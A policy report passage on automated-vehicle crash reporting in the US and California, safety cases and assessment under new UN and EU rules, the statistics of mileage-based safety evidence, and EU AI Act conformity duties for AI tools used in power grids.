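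The periods start when the company receives notice of the crash, which NHTSA defines broadly enough to include an unverified news article, customer complaint or lawsuit. A vehicle can be "involved" without touching anything, for instance if it brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide. When a company learns something materially new about a crash it reported under the five-day rule, it must send an update by the 15th of the following month.

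The 2025 version dropped the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle was towed, or report minor damage when another vehicle runs into a stationary robotaxi. They also don't have to file monthly reports when they have nothing to report. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that these and other changes cut the yearly paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

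Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* welcomed the decision to keep the order, but criticised NHTSA for excluding some crashes and doing little about underreporting. Underreporting is the more serious problem because NHTSA cannot see crashes that manufacturers never learn about. Excluding minor bumps also loses some information, but the agency at least knows which crashes it has left out.

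NHTSA reviewed the order again in 2026 and left it unchanged. One commenter asked the agency to drop Level 2 systems from it, but the agency refused because reports on those systems had informed many investigations. It also rejected requests to collect data on near misses and total mileage, mainly because of the extra work.

The order runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation. In the meantime, the agency needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the information. The office last gave approval in March 2023, for three years, so NHTSA applied in May 2026 to have it reinstated. Under federal law, nobody has to answer an agency's request for information that lacks this approval, so a gap in approval would give a company an argument for not reporting.

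### What California adds

The California DMV requires companies to send it the same crash reports as NHTSA, by the same deadlines. If NHTSA rescinds its order, the June 2025 requirements will still apply in California. Previously, *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations required companies to report collisions within ten days, but only for vehicles on testing permits.

The state has also replaced its well-known disengagement reports, in which companies listed the occasions when a test vehicle's automation failed or its driver had to take over. Four new kinds of data take their place:

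| Report | What it covers | Permits |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Malfunctions that prevent the ADS from driving reliably | Testing and commercial |
| Immobilized vehicles | Driverless vehicles that stop in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves or drives them | Testing and commercial |
| Hard braking | Braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts speed by 3 m/s (about 11 km/h) or more, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher | Testing only |
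| Miles travelled | Distance each vehicle drove in autonomous mode | Testing and commercial |

Commercial operators file their reports every quarter. For each immobilized vehicle, they must state how long it was stuck, what they tried before sending a person, whether it blocked emergency services or a railway, and whether other vehicles in the fleet stopped at the same time.

The last item could reveal another fleet-wide failure like the San Francisco power cut, but the definition may be too narrow. The California Assembly Transportation Committee uses the power cut as an example of immobilization, but also notes that the Waymo cars eventually completed their trips. A car that waits ten minutes for remote advice and then drives on does not need anyone to retrieve or drive it, so many of the long stops that night might not have counted as immobilizations.

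The hard-braking report also has a gap, because commercial robotaxi fleets do not have to file it. Such a fleet probably does far more driving among the public than any test fleet. The committee cites research finding that 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, which sudden braking can cause.

### One crash, several reports

Suppose a robotaxi on a commercial permit runs a red light in San Francisco on the evening of Tuesday 6 October 2026 and hits a cyclist, who goes to hospital. The car is too damaged to drive itself and blocks a lane for 40 minutes, until a company technician arrives and drives it away. A police officer hands the technician a notice of noncompliance, which California police have been able to issue to robotaxi companies since July 2026, and marks it for priority review. The company knows about the crash immediately.

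| Deadline | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 7 October | Send the police notice to the California DMV, within 24 hours of receiving it. Without the priority mark, it would have 72 hours. |
| Sunday 11 October | Report the crash to NHTSA and send the full report to the DMV. The five-day deadline does not move for weekends. |
| Monday 16 November | Update the federal report if the company learned something materially new in October. The 15th is a Sunday, and this deadline does move. |
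| Thursday 31 December | Include the blocked lane in the quarterly immobilization report and the car's distance in the mileage report. |
| 6 October 2029 | Keep the sensor data from the 30 seconds before the crash until at least this date. |

The company would not file a hard-braking report, however sharply the car braked, because it is not operating under a testing permit. If a failed sensor contributed to the crash, the company should probably include the failure in its quarterly report on system failures. The rule's wording is awkward here, because one paragraph describes failures after which a fallback user took over, and a robotaxi has no fallback user. But the next paragraph requires every company with a commercial permit to file a report.

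If the company decides that its software has a safety defect, it must file a defect report with NHTSA, normally within five working days, and send the DMV a copy the same day. The DMV can also demand video, sensor data and the software version. It sets no fixed deadline for the reply, but can require a quick one if it suspects an imminent hazard. Covington notes that the Public Utilities Commission's separate rules for passenger services also apply.

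One crash seems to require a lot of paperwork, some of which overlaps. The police notice has the weakest safeguard. An officer who stops a robotaxi and leaves the notice in the car does not have to send the DMV a copy, so the state relies on the company to forward a complaint against itself.

### Confidentiality

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but a company can ask it to withhold three items: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. The company must justify its request and mark the exact words it wants withheld from the account. The agency keeps the information confidential until its chief counsel decides on the request. It also removes personal information and the exact date, according to its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

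Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details of a crash secret. A detailed account could reveal how the software ranks hazards, and a company may write less if it expects its first guesses to appear in the press. Without the account, though, readers may learn that a robotaxi hit a cyclist but not who turned in front of whom. Competitors would probably gain little from knowing whether a car was inside its operational design domain, while a crash outside it would suggest that the company's basic limits had failed. A sensible compromise would be to publish a plain description of how everyone moved and whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and to withhold technical details of the software.

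NHTSA cannot share confidential items in the reports with state officials or the public. California therefore requires companies to send the full content of each report to its DMV, although this does not make that content public.

Secrecy is easier to justify for power grids than for robotaxis, because a saboteur could use a description of what caused one blackout to cause another but would gain little from a description of how a robotaxi made a turn. The Department of Energy publishes summaries of grid disturbances that give the area, the type of event and the number of customers affected, but it generally keeps the written descriptions confidential.

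### Why raw counts mislead

Since 2021, companies have reported 1,352 automated-vehicle crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The vehicles have probably driven much further in California, which has been the centre of testing and robotaxi services, so its higher count doesn't show that they are more dangerous there.

NHTSA does not routinely collect the mileage needed to compare companies' crash rates. A company with 100 crashes in 50 million miles has five times as many crashes as one with 20 in 4 million, but it has only two crashes per million miles, while the other has five. NHTSA defends the omission by describing its reporting order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and it can request mileage when it investigates. That is a fair account of what the agency needs, but people will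 still use the published counts to compare companies.

Even with mileage data, reported crashes would be hard to compare between manufacturers of Level 2 cars. Some manufacturers receive data from a car almost immediately after a crash, while others may hear about it only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA warns that manufacturers with better-connected cars may report more crashes for this reason alone. A ranking by reported crashes could therefore penalise the companies that monitor their cars best. Counts from before and after June 2025 are also not directly comparable, because NHTSA changed which crashes companies must report.

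Companies usually know when their driverless vehicles crash, so California's mileage reports should make it possible to calculate the vehicles' crash rates in the state. But a fleet that drives mostly at night on wide suburban roads could have a lower rate than one in central San Francisco even if it would be no safer on the same streets.

### What a log may not explain

Good records sometimes let investigators find the exact cause of a crash. In the Pony.ai crash, a diagnostic function mistook a harmless rounding error for a sign that the car was in the wrong place, which caused the ADS to shut down. Engineers could find and correct the faulty code. In Tempe, the NTSB could trace the software's mistakes because the software stored the label it gave each object.

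Some newer systems produce no such trail. In an end-to-end system, a single AI model turns sensor data into driving decisions, and it may never label the cyclist as anything. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that these systems make it harder to see how a decision was made, to reproduce it and to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed that the group first identify the problems and then consider whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements. A DSSAD would still show that such a system was driving, and the sensor data might show the cyclist clearly, but neither would explain why the car failed to brake.

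Investigators examining a machine-learning grid tool could face the same difficulty. If the company had kept the original readings and the exact version of the model, investigators could rerun the case, changing one reading at a time, to see whether the tool still advised disconnecting the district. That would show which readings the advice depended on, though perhaps not why the model had learned to rely on them. If the supplier had updated the model without keeping a copy of the old version, investigators could not run this test.

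## Safety cases and audits for automated vehicles

Logs and crash reports help investigators after something has gone wrong. Before an automated driving system (ADS) goes into public use, a regulator has to rely on the company's safety case and on whatever the regulator can check independently. The new UN rules and California's regulations both require safety cases but differ in who reviews them. US federal law does not require one.

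### A safety case for one hazard

Suppose a robotaxi is driving along a dry street lined with parked cars when a child steps out from behind one, 12 metres ahead. This hazard might take up a few pages of a full safety case, which would cover many others. The figures here are illustrative.

The company starts with a claim, which has to be narrow enough to support. For example, it could claim that the car can stop for any child who comes into view at least 12 metres ahead. A claim that the car will never hit a child is too broad, because a child can step out one metre from the bumper.

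The argument then breaks the claim into steps that the company can test. The ADS recognises that parked cars could hide someone, and slows to 30 km/h. When a child appears, the ADS starts braking within half a second. The brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. At 30 km/h the car travels about 4 metres before the brakes act and 5 metres while braking, so it stops with roughly 3 metres to spare.

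| Speed when the child appears | Distance needed to stop | Result if the child is 12 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9.1 m | Stops in time |
| 40 km/h | 14.4 m | Hits the child at about 21 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 20.7 m | Hits the child at about 40 km/h |

Most of the safety comes from slowing down before any child is visible. At 50 km/h, the car would travel nearly 14 metres while braking, so it could not stop in time even if it reacted instantly.

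Each step needs its own evidence. The company's fleet records could show how fast its cars pass parked vehicles. Track tests could use a child-sized dummy that moves out from behind a parked car, and simulations could vary the light, the child's height and the gap between the cars. Ordinary brake tests would support the last step.

A safety case should also list the doubts that remain. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second each second, the car needs almost 13 metres to stop and the claim fails. The company could fix that by slowing to 25 km/h in the rain, or by excluding heavy rain from the operational design domain. Other doubts are harder to remove. A test dummy doesn't hesitate or double back as a child might. If the child appears only 6 metres ahead, a car doing 30 km/h will still hit the child at about 24 km/h. The company has to argue that this risk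 is acceptable, which depends on how often children step out that close and how well a good human driver would do.

### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) base ADS approval on arguments of this kind. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said in March 2026 that the texts rely more on the safety case, the safety management system and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The draft set no numerical performance limits, according to the law firm Sidley's commentary *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, but it did include some absolute rules, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision".

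The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US carmakers' trade association, supported the draft overall but objected to that rule, arguing that an absolute ban ignores hidden objects, unpredictable road users and the physics of stopping. The rule is less absolute than it looks, because it depends on what counts as "causing" a collision. If a child appears from behind parked cars 6 metres ahead, a car doing 30 km/h that hits the child arguably did not cause the collision, but one doing 50 km/h arguably did. An assessor will have to decide such cases without a numerical threshold.

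The safety management system covers the company rather than the car. It sets out who is responsible for safety, how staff report hazards and who can stop a release, from development until the vehicles leave service. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists what an authority should look for in the company's safety policy, including its principles, governance structure, evidence of commitment and ways of involving staff in a safety culture. An audit might reveal that nobody read engineers' reports of near misses beside a school. It would not show whether the car brakes in time, so the rules also require a safety case for the ADS.

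The company must support its safety case with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, because each has a different weakness. Simulation can run the child example thousands of times, but if the simulated camera detects a child more easily than the real one does, every run repeats the same mistake. Track tests use real cameras and brakes but cover far fewer situations. Road driving shows how the car behaves in ordinary traffic but may never include the emergency itself. The rules therefore require the company to show that its simulations are credible, for instance by checking them against track results. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the draft even covered the qualifications of individual simulation staff. That seems excessive if the company can show that the simulated and real cars stop in the same place.

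### What the assessor does

Under Regulation 185, an approval authority, or a technical service working for it, audits the safety management system, examines the test methods and reviews the safety case. It can also test the vehicle. To check how the vehicle responds to a child, a good assessor would choose a test the company had not rehearsed, such as a child-sized dummy emerging from behind a van at dusk.

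Regulation 185 does not yet give assessors a complete guide. A UK paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some of its requirements have no assessment instructions and some instructions correspond to no requirement. The UK asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. Countries can also use a new series of workshops, which began in October, to discuss how to apply the rules. According to a November GlobalAutoRegs entry, the working party on automated vehicles has sent its guidance on interpreting both texts to WP.29, the UN forum that adopts vehicle rules.

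Approval becomes more complicated when one company supplies the ADS and another builds the car. The UK and its vehicle certification agency have suggested ways to approve an ADS as a separate unit, so that assessors need not repeat the same work for every model that uses it. They also warned that the requirements are hard to divide, that a supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. In the child example, for instance, neither company could support the claim alone, because the supplier's software decides when to brake but the distance the car then needs depends on the carmaker's brakes and tyres.

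### How good is a "competent and careful" driver?

The UN rules require an ADS to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Critics on both sides of the American debate consider this too vague. Consumer Reports (2026) wanted NHTSA to clarify how to measure equivalence if it used the benchmark. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that the benchmark cannot currently be quantified, and preferred to rely for now on the principle that an ADS must be free of unreasonable risk. That principle doesn't set a measurable threshold either, though US courts and regulators have more experience with it.

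In the child example, the result depends on which human driver the company imagines. Suppose a driver takes one second to start braking and then brakes as hard as the robotaxi does:

| Who is driving | Speed when the child appears 12 m ahead | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Alert human who does not anticipate | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| ADS that does not anticipate | 50 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Human who slows beside parked cars | 30 km/h | 15 km/h |
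| ADS that slows beside parked cars | 30 km/h | No impact |

An ADS that kept driving at 50 km/h would do better than the first human because it reacts faster, but much worse than the second. Some driver models that regulators have used cover only the emergency, with a driver who either does nothing or brakes fully once the danger is clear. They leave out how a careful driver anticipates danger.

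A proposed addition to the UN guidance would let manufacturers compare the ADS with a reference driver, assess whether it behaves as a good driver should, or combine the two. The guidance would not presume that any approach is better, but manufacturers would have to explain their choice and select any driver data appropriately. This flexibility makes sense for rules that cover both lorries and shuttles. However, it also lets a company choose a benchmark that is easy to meet, so assessors should examine the choice of benchmark before they look at the test results.

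### Adopted in June, but not yet in force

WP.29 voted for both texts on 24 June 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement voted on Regulation 185, and that the vote was unanimous. News reports called this "adoption", and UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

The United Nations notified countries of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026, which opened a six-month period for objections. The regulation will be legally adopted and enter into force unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties object, so blocking it would take 13 objections. That seems unlikely after a unanimous vote, so Regulation 185 should take effect around the end of January 2027. Reports that it took effect in July 2026 are wrong.

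Once the regulation is in force, countries that apply it will recognise each other's approvals. A company that gets its ADS approved in one of these countries will not need to repeat the technical approval in the others, though it must still follow their traffic and licensing laws.

GTR 26 contains the same technical requirements but belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Thirteen countries voted to establish GTR 26, and it needs no objection period, but it doesn't bind any company by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for incorporating the text, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot. The 1998 agreement does not provide for mutual recognition. Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

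### How other rules compare

The other main rules range from binding law to guidance that companies can ignore.

| Rules | Who reviews the vehicle before public use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval authority | Binding. Numbers are limited, except for automated parking |
| California | California DMV | Binding, with some provisions starting later |
| Great Britain | Government, under a new authorisation scheme | Act passed, but the scheme is not yet operating |
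| China's GB 44721 | Government | Adopted. Applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028 |
| US federal rules for ADS | Nobody, unless the vehicle needs an exemption from existing standards | A bill, proposals and voluntary guidance |

The EU regulated fully automated vehicles before the UN did. Since 2022, its regulation has required authorities to assess the manufacturer's safety concept, audit its safety management system and test the vehicle. Until 2026, a manufacturer could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year across the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed rules for automated valet parking, in which a car finds its own parking space. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), published in June, brought valet parking systems into the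 normal approval scheme with no limit on numbers, but the cap still applies to robotaxis.

The parking rules are stricter about collisions than the EU's general rules. The car may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle that crosses its path. Tests include moving objects that are hidden at first, like the child in the example. At 10 km/h, the car in the example would stop in about 2 metres, so the stricter duty is realistic at walking or jogging speeds.

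Several tests in the parking rules use the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The manufacturer specifies this object. The definition is weak because a system that could not detect a crawling toddler might pass those tests with a larger dummy. The general duty to avoid collisions still covers the toddler, but the approval authority should address this weakness through its powers to set the pass marks and require extra scenarios.

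A company in California needs three successive permits, first to test with a safety driver, then to test without one, and finally to deploy its vehicles commercially. At each testing stage, it must complete at least 50,000 miles for a light vehicle or 500,000 for a heavy one. The DMV also requires a safety case before a company can operate without a driver. California's system is therefore much closer to the European practice of checking safety before deployment than to the federal system.

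Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for overall road safety to improve as a result. The government does not appear to have issued a final statement yet. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to inform technical approval in the UK.

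China has put more specific requirements in the rule itself. In January 2026, its delegate told the UN working party that the national standard was based on the draft GTR but had additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). For example, when a fallback user does not respond, a Level 3 car must be capable of changing lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Afterwards, the ADS must stay off until someone restarts the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' summary gives the publication date as 30 July 2026, the same day as the UN notice on Regulation 185, which may explain some of the confusion about dates.

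In the United States, no federal rule requires a safety case. The SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace many state rules. It does not appear to have become law. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary scheme for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles, but the agency does not seem to have finalised it. In 2026 NHTSA also asked for comments on interim guidance for exemptions that allow commercial deployment. The agency plans to update its voluntary guidance and may add chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. A company could ignore all of that guidance without breaking the law, as long as its vehicles met existing standards and had no safety defect.

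### What 50,000 miles can show

The minimum mileage California requires is far too low to show that an ADS kills fewer people than human drivers do.

If fatal crashes happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

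In 2025, US roads had roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The table counts each fatal crash as one death, which makes little difference at this scale.

| Miles with no deaths | Upper bound, per 100 million miles | Compared with the US rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6,000 | About 5,500 times as high |
| 500,000 | 600 | About 550 times as high |
| 273 million | 1.1 | Equal |

Most human drivers cover 50,000 miles without killing anyone, so a car that does the same could be very safe or fairly dangerous. It may be much safer than a human driver, and its short record doesn't imply that it is 5,500 times as dangerous.

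Kalra and Paddock reached a similar total of 275 million miles in *Driving to Safety*, which researchers still use, for example in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026). A company with 100 test cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would need about 27 years to drive that far. If one person died during testing, the upper bound would rise to about 4.7/*n*, and the company would need about 430 million miles.

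The EU's 2022 regulation has the same difficulty. It gives an indicative acceptable rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has published guidance on setting such targets. ETSC has argued that the targets should be stricter than recent accident rates for the same area and type of service, because old national averages could lower the standard.

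Tests based on more common events give useful results much sooner. American police record about two crashes per million miles, so 1.5 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that an ADS was no worse on that measure. That is still three times California's distance for heavy vehicles. But a system that has fewer minor collisions will not necessarily kill fewer pedestrians.

By the same rule, if the car in the child example stops in all 60 track tests, the company can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate under those conditions is below about 5%. One failure in 20 would be appalling, so the company also needs simulations and an explanation of why the car stops.

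California's mileage minimums still have some value because they give a company time to discover crude faults and encounter ordinary problems, such as roadworks and badly parked vans. But 50,000 miles on wide, quiet roads would be little evidence of how a vehicle would handle a narrow street beside a school. The DMV should treat the miles as a condition for submitting a safety case, not as proof that the case is right.

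### When the software changes

All these calculations assume the car stays the same. If a company tests ten software versions over 500,000 miles, each version has driven 50,000 miles on average. The company can reuse results from earlier versions only if it can argue that the changes didn't affect them.

A small change to the model can invalidate the safety claim in the child example. If engineers retrain the model to recognise cyclists better, the new version might start braking for small pedestrians 0.4 seconds later. At 30 km/h the car would then need about 12.5 metres to stop, so the claim would no longer hold, even though the car had become safer for cyclists.

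A UN paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes an approach in which regulated safety systems do not keep learning while they drive. When a company retrains a model, it creates a new version of the system, which it must validate and verify again, have reassessed, and release through the controlled process for software updates in UN Regulation 156. Repeating every test for every minor correction would be wasteful, so in practice the company has to work out which claims a change could affect. Engineers can often trace this in ordinary software, but it is harder with a retrained neural network because new training examples can alter behaviour in seemingly unrelated situations.

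The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents manufacturers, warned that extensive documentation could freeze designs and slow improvements. It wanted to avoid full recertification for small changes to the operational design domain. Delaying an update that fixes a dangerous fault can lead to deaths. One compromise would be to require every version to pass a fixed set of critical tests, including the child example, and to reserve a full review for larger changes.

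In October 2026 the Netherlands presented the UN group on AI with a different approach, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises. Companies would run an audited AI management system alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover training data, model development, validation, control of changes and monitoring on the road. Regulators would not need special tests for each AI product or a new approval for each model update. This would suit a company that retrains its models every few weeks. However, a well-run process can still produce a bad model, and an auditor who has approved the process would not know if a new version brakes later than the previous one. The approach would be safer if combined with the fixed tests.

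### Why end-to-end models trouble auditors

The argument in the child example had separate steps for anticipating, detecting and braking. Many automated driving systems have components that roughly match the first two, so an assessor can examine each one. An end-to-end system, which uses a single AI model, may have no internal signal that means "someone could be behind that car".

The assessor can still test whether the whole car slows down and stops. It is harder to know why the car does this, and therefore whether it would do the same on a different street. The model may have learned that parked cars can hide people, or it may slow because the test street is narrow and would drive past the same cars at 50 km/h on a wider road.

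Japan's October paper acknowledges that these systems are difficult to explain, but also that they can respond more flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. A driving test is weaker evidence of safety for these systems than for people, even though examiners don't inspect how a person's brain works either. An examiner can assume that a candidate who stops for a child in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat, but that isn't a safe assumption about a neural network.

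Some newer models also take spoken or written instructions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) examines vision-language-action models, which combine camera images with language to decide how to drive. It argues that instructions create hazards that other automated vehicles do not have. It proposes a method called RAISE, which extends the usual hazard analysis to cover instructions and supplies reusable patterns for the safety case, and applies it to a reference system called SimLingo. In the child example, a passenger might say "hurry up, I'm late" just as the car reaches the parked vehicles. The company would also need to claim that no instruction can make the car pass them faster than 30 km/h, and support that claim with evidence from many differently worded requests.

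### When a company argues its own case

The most obvious objection to safety cases is that the company writes them. It chooses the claims, runs most of the tests and profits if the regulator accepts the case. Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

An accident outside the car industry supports the warning. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer's safety case had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. An official review found that the people involved in preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Cruise had also published a safety report before its robotaxi dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco.

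The company writes the safety case partly because only it knows the system well enough. A regulator that wrote the case would depend on the company for nearly every fact, and would then be judging its own work. A written claim also gives outsiders something definite to challenge. Anyone with a test track and a dummy can check whether a car stops within 12 metres, whereas a claim like "Our cars are safe around children" is almost impossible to check.

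*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle et al., 2026) proposes judging a safety case's credibility from the bottom up, by examining each piece of evidence and how well it supports each claim, then considering the claims together. It presents this method as a starting point, not as conclusive on its own. In the child example, the method would expose a company that had excellent brake tests but no evidence that its cars slow down beside parked vehicles. It would be less likely to reveal a hazard the company had never thought of, so the assessor also needs people to look for missing claims.

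How independent the assessor must be is still in dispute. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants companies to be allowed to use reviewers from a separate part of the same organisation. It argues that outside review would put trade secrets at risk and that there may not be enough qualified reviewers. It also claims that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the UN draft expected. If so, that is a good reason to build the capacity, not to let companies approve themselves. Internal reviewers can find mistakes early, when they are easier to fix, but they are a weak final check because their employer loses money if they reject a safety case.

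Mutual recognition makes the quality of the assessor more important. Under the 1958 agreement, a company can seek approval in one country and sell in many, so it has some reason to choose a less demanding authority. Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for authorities would also apply to countries that receive an approved vehicle, and the UK explained that they would apply only to the authority granting the approval. A receiving country could therefore have to rely on a review that its own experts would have handled differently. It can still monitor how the vehicles perform, and the in-service reports will show whether their performance matches the company's claims.

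American courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation fears that lawyers would use safety cases against the companies that wrote them, and it wants protection for internal safety analyses. The concern is legitimate. A company that writes "we cannot stop for a child who appears 6 metres ahead" is being honest, but that sentence would badly hurt its defence in court after a crash. If companies are punished for such honesty, they will leave out their doubts, which are often what an assessor most needs to read. Complete secrecy would be worse, since an injured family should be able to find out whether the company knew of a problem it could have fixed. Legislators could protect companies that disclosed a doubt to the regulator and acted on it, but not companies that kept it to themselves.

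## Evidence required before AI is used in energy systems

From 2 December 2027, a company that sells a high-risk AI tool to a European grid operator must compile a substantial file of evidence, but it will check the file itself and need not send it to anyone before the sale. Nuclear operators, who supply the same grid, have worked under much stricter rules for decades. A company that seeks approval for an automated driving system under the new UN rules will also face a stricter test, because it will have to convince an assessor that the system is safe.

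### What goes into the file

The EU AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, imposes several separate duties that together produce the evidence file for an AI system, such as a tool that recommends disconnecting 150 MW of customers during a storm.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI tool to identify the foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and to keep reviewing them while the tool is in use. The provider must first try to remove each risk through design, then control what remains, and then inform deployers and train them where appropriate. If a tool performs badly when substation readings arrive late, and the provider could feasibly have fixed the fault, a warning in the manual is not enough. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not define "acceptable" or specify who judges, so in practice the provider decides.

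The provider must test the tool before selling it, against measures and probability thresholds fixed in advance. This stops the provider from lowering the pass mark after a bad result, but the provider still chooses it. If the pass mark is 300 simulated storms without a bad recommendation, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, by the rule of three. A network company that used the tool 50 times a year might then get a bad recommendation every two years.

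Article 10 requires the data to be sufficiently representative and to reflect the place where the deployer will use the tool. The provider must also identify gaps, which are likely because serious grid failures are rare and years of records may contain only a handful. The Act presumes that a tool suits its setting if the provider trained and tested it on data from that kind of setting. This presumption would probably not apply in Spain to a tool trained only on the Dutch grid.

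Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. It also requires resistance to faulty inputs and to attacks, such as tampering with the training data. Article 17, which deals with the company more than the tool, requires a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data and later changes, and a record of which managers are responsible. This is the closest thing in the Act to a carmaker's safety management system.

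Before the sale, the provider must finish technical documentation showing that the tool meets the Act's requirements. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years, which may be much longer than the logs are kept.

### Who checks it

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI for electricity use "internal control", which does not involve a notified body (an independent organisation that checks products). Providers check their own quality management system and documentation, and whether they developed the tool as documented. They then sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark. The national authority can demand the documentation later, but it has to give a reason.

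The Act treats biometric systems, such as face matching, more strictly than AI used in power grids. A notified body must assess a biometric system if its provider has not fully applied harmonised standards or if none exist. A tool that helps decide which district loses power does not need this outside review, even when no standard exists.

There are practical reasons to let companies assess their own AI systems. Few organisations understand both machine learning and power systems, and a queue for outside assessment could delay useful tools. The Commission can extend outside assessment to electricity without new legislation, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It will find it hard to judge how well internal control works if the files stay with the companies that wrote them.

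The Act's emergency procedure is stricter than the ordinary one in one respect: it requires an official to review the system. To protect key infrastructure, an authority can let a company use a high-risk system for a limited time before the assessment is complete, but only if the authority itself concludes that the system meets the requirements.

Article 27 of the Act exempts critical infrastructure from its fundamental rights assessment. Without the exemption, many power companies would have had to write down, before first using an AI tool, who it might harm and what they would do if that happened. For load-shedding, the list would presumably include people who depend on medical equipment at home. The Act requires no comparable document from the company that runs the grid.

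### The missing standards

Providers assess their own compliance, so the criteria they use are important. Harmonised standards are meant to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into criteria an engineer can check. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows one is presumed to comply.

EN 18286, the only such standard so far, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by two European standards bodies, describes it as not specific to any sector. A provider that follows it can presume that its procedures are adequate, but not that its tool gives good advice. This presumption starts only after a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, not when the standards bodies publish it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the standard's content and submits the reference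 if satisfied. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and the reference to 14 October.

The standards that matter more for the AI tool itself are still drafts. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists work on risk management, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, but none of the major standards it lists is specific to electricity. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May.

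A catalogue entry for the draft logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. If the Commission took as long as it did over EN 18286, the presumption would begin around 1 September, three months before the duties apply. That is hardly enough time for a provider to redesign its logs, so it will have to work from the draft and risk later changes.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that an AI Act standard could skip its final vote if the earlier consultation went well. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary, and says that comments from the consultation will go into the next version. The first edition could therefore be published with faults that reviewers had already pointed out, though that may still be better than having no standard in December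 2027. In late November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more transparency about how these standards are developed.

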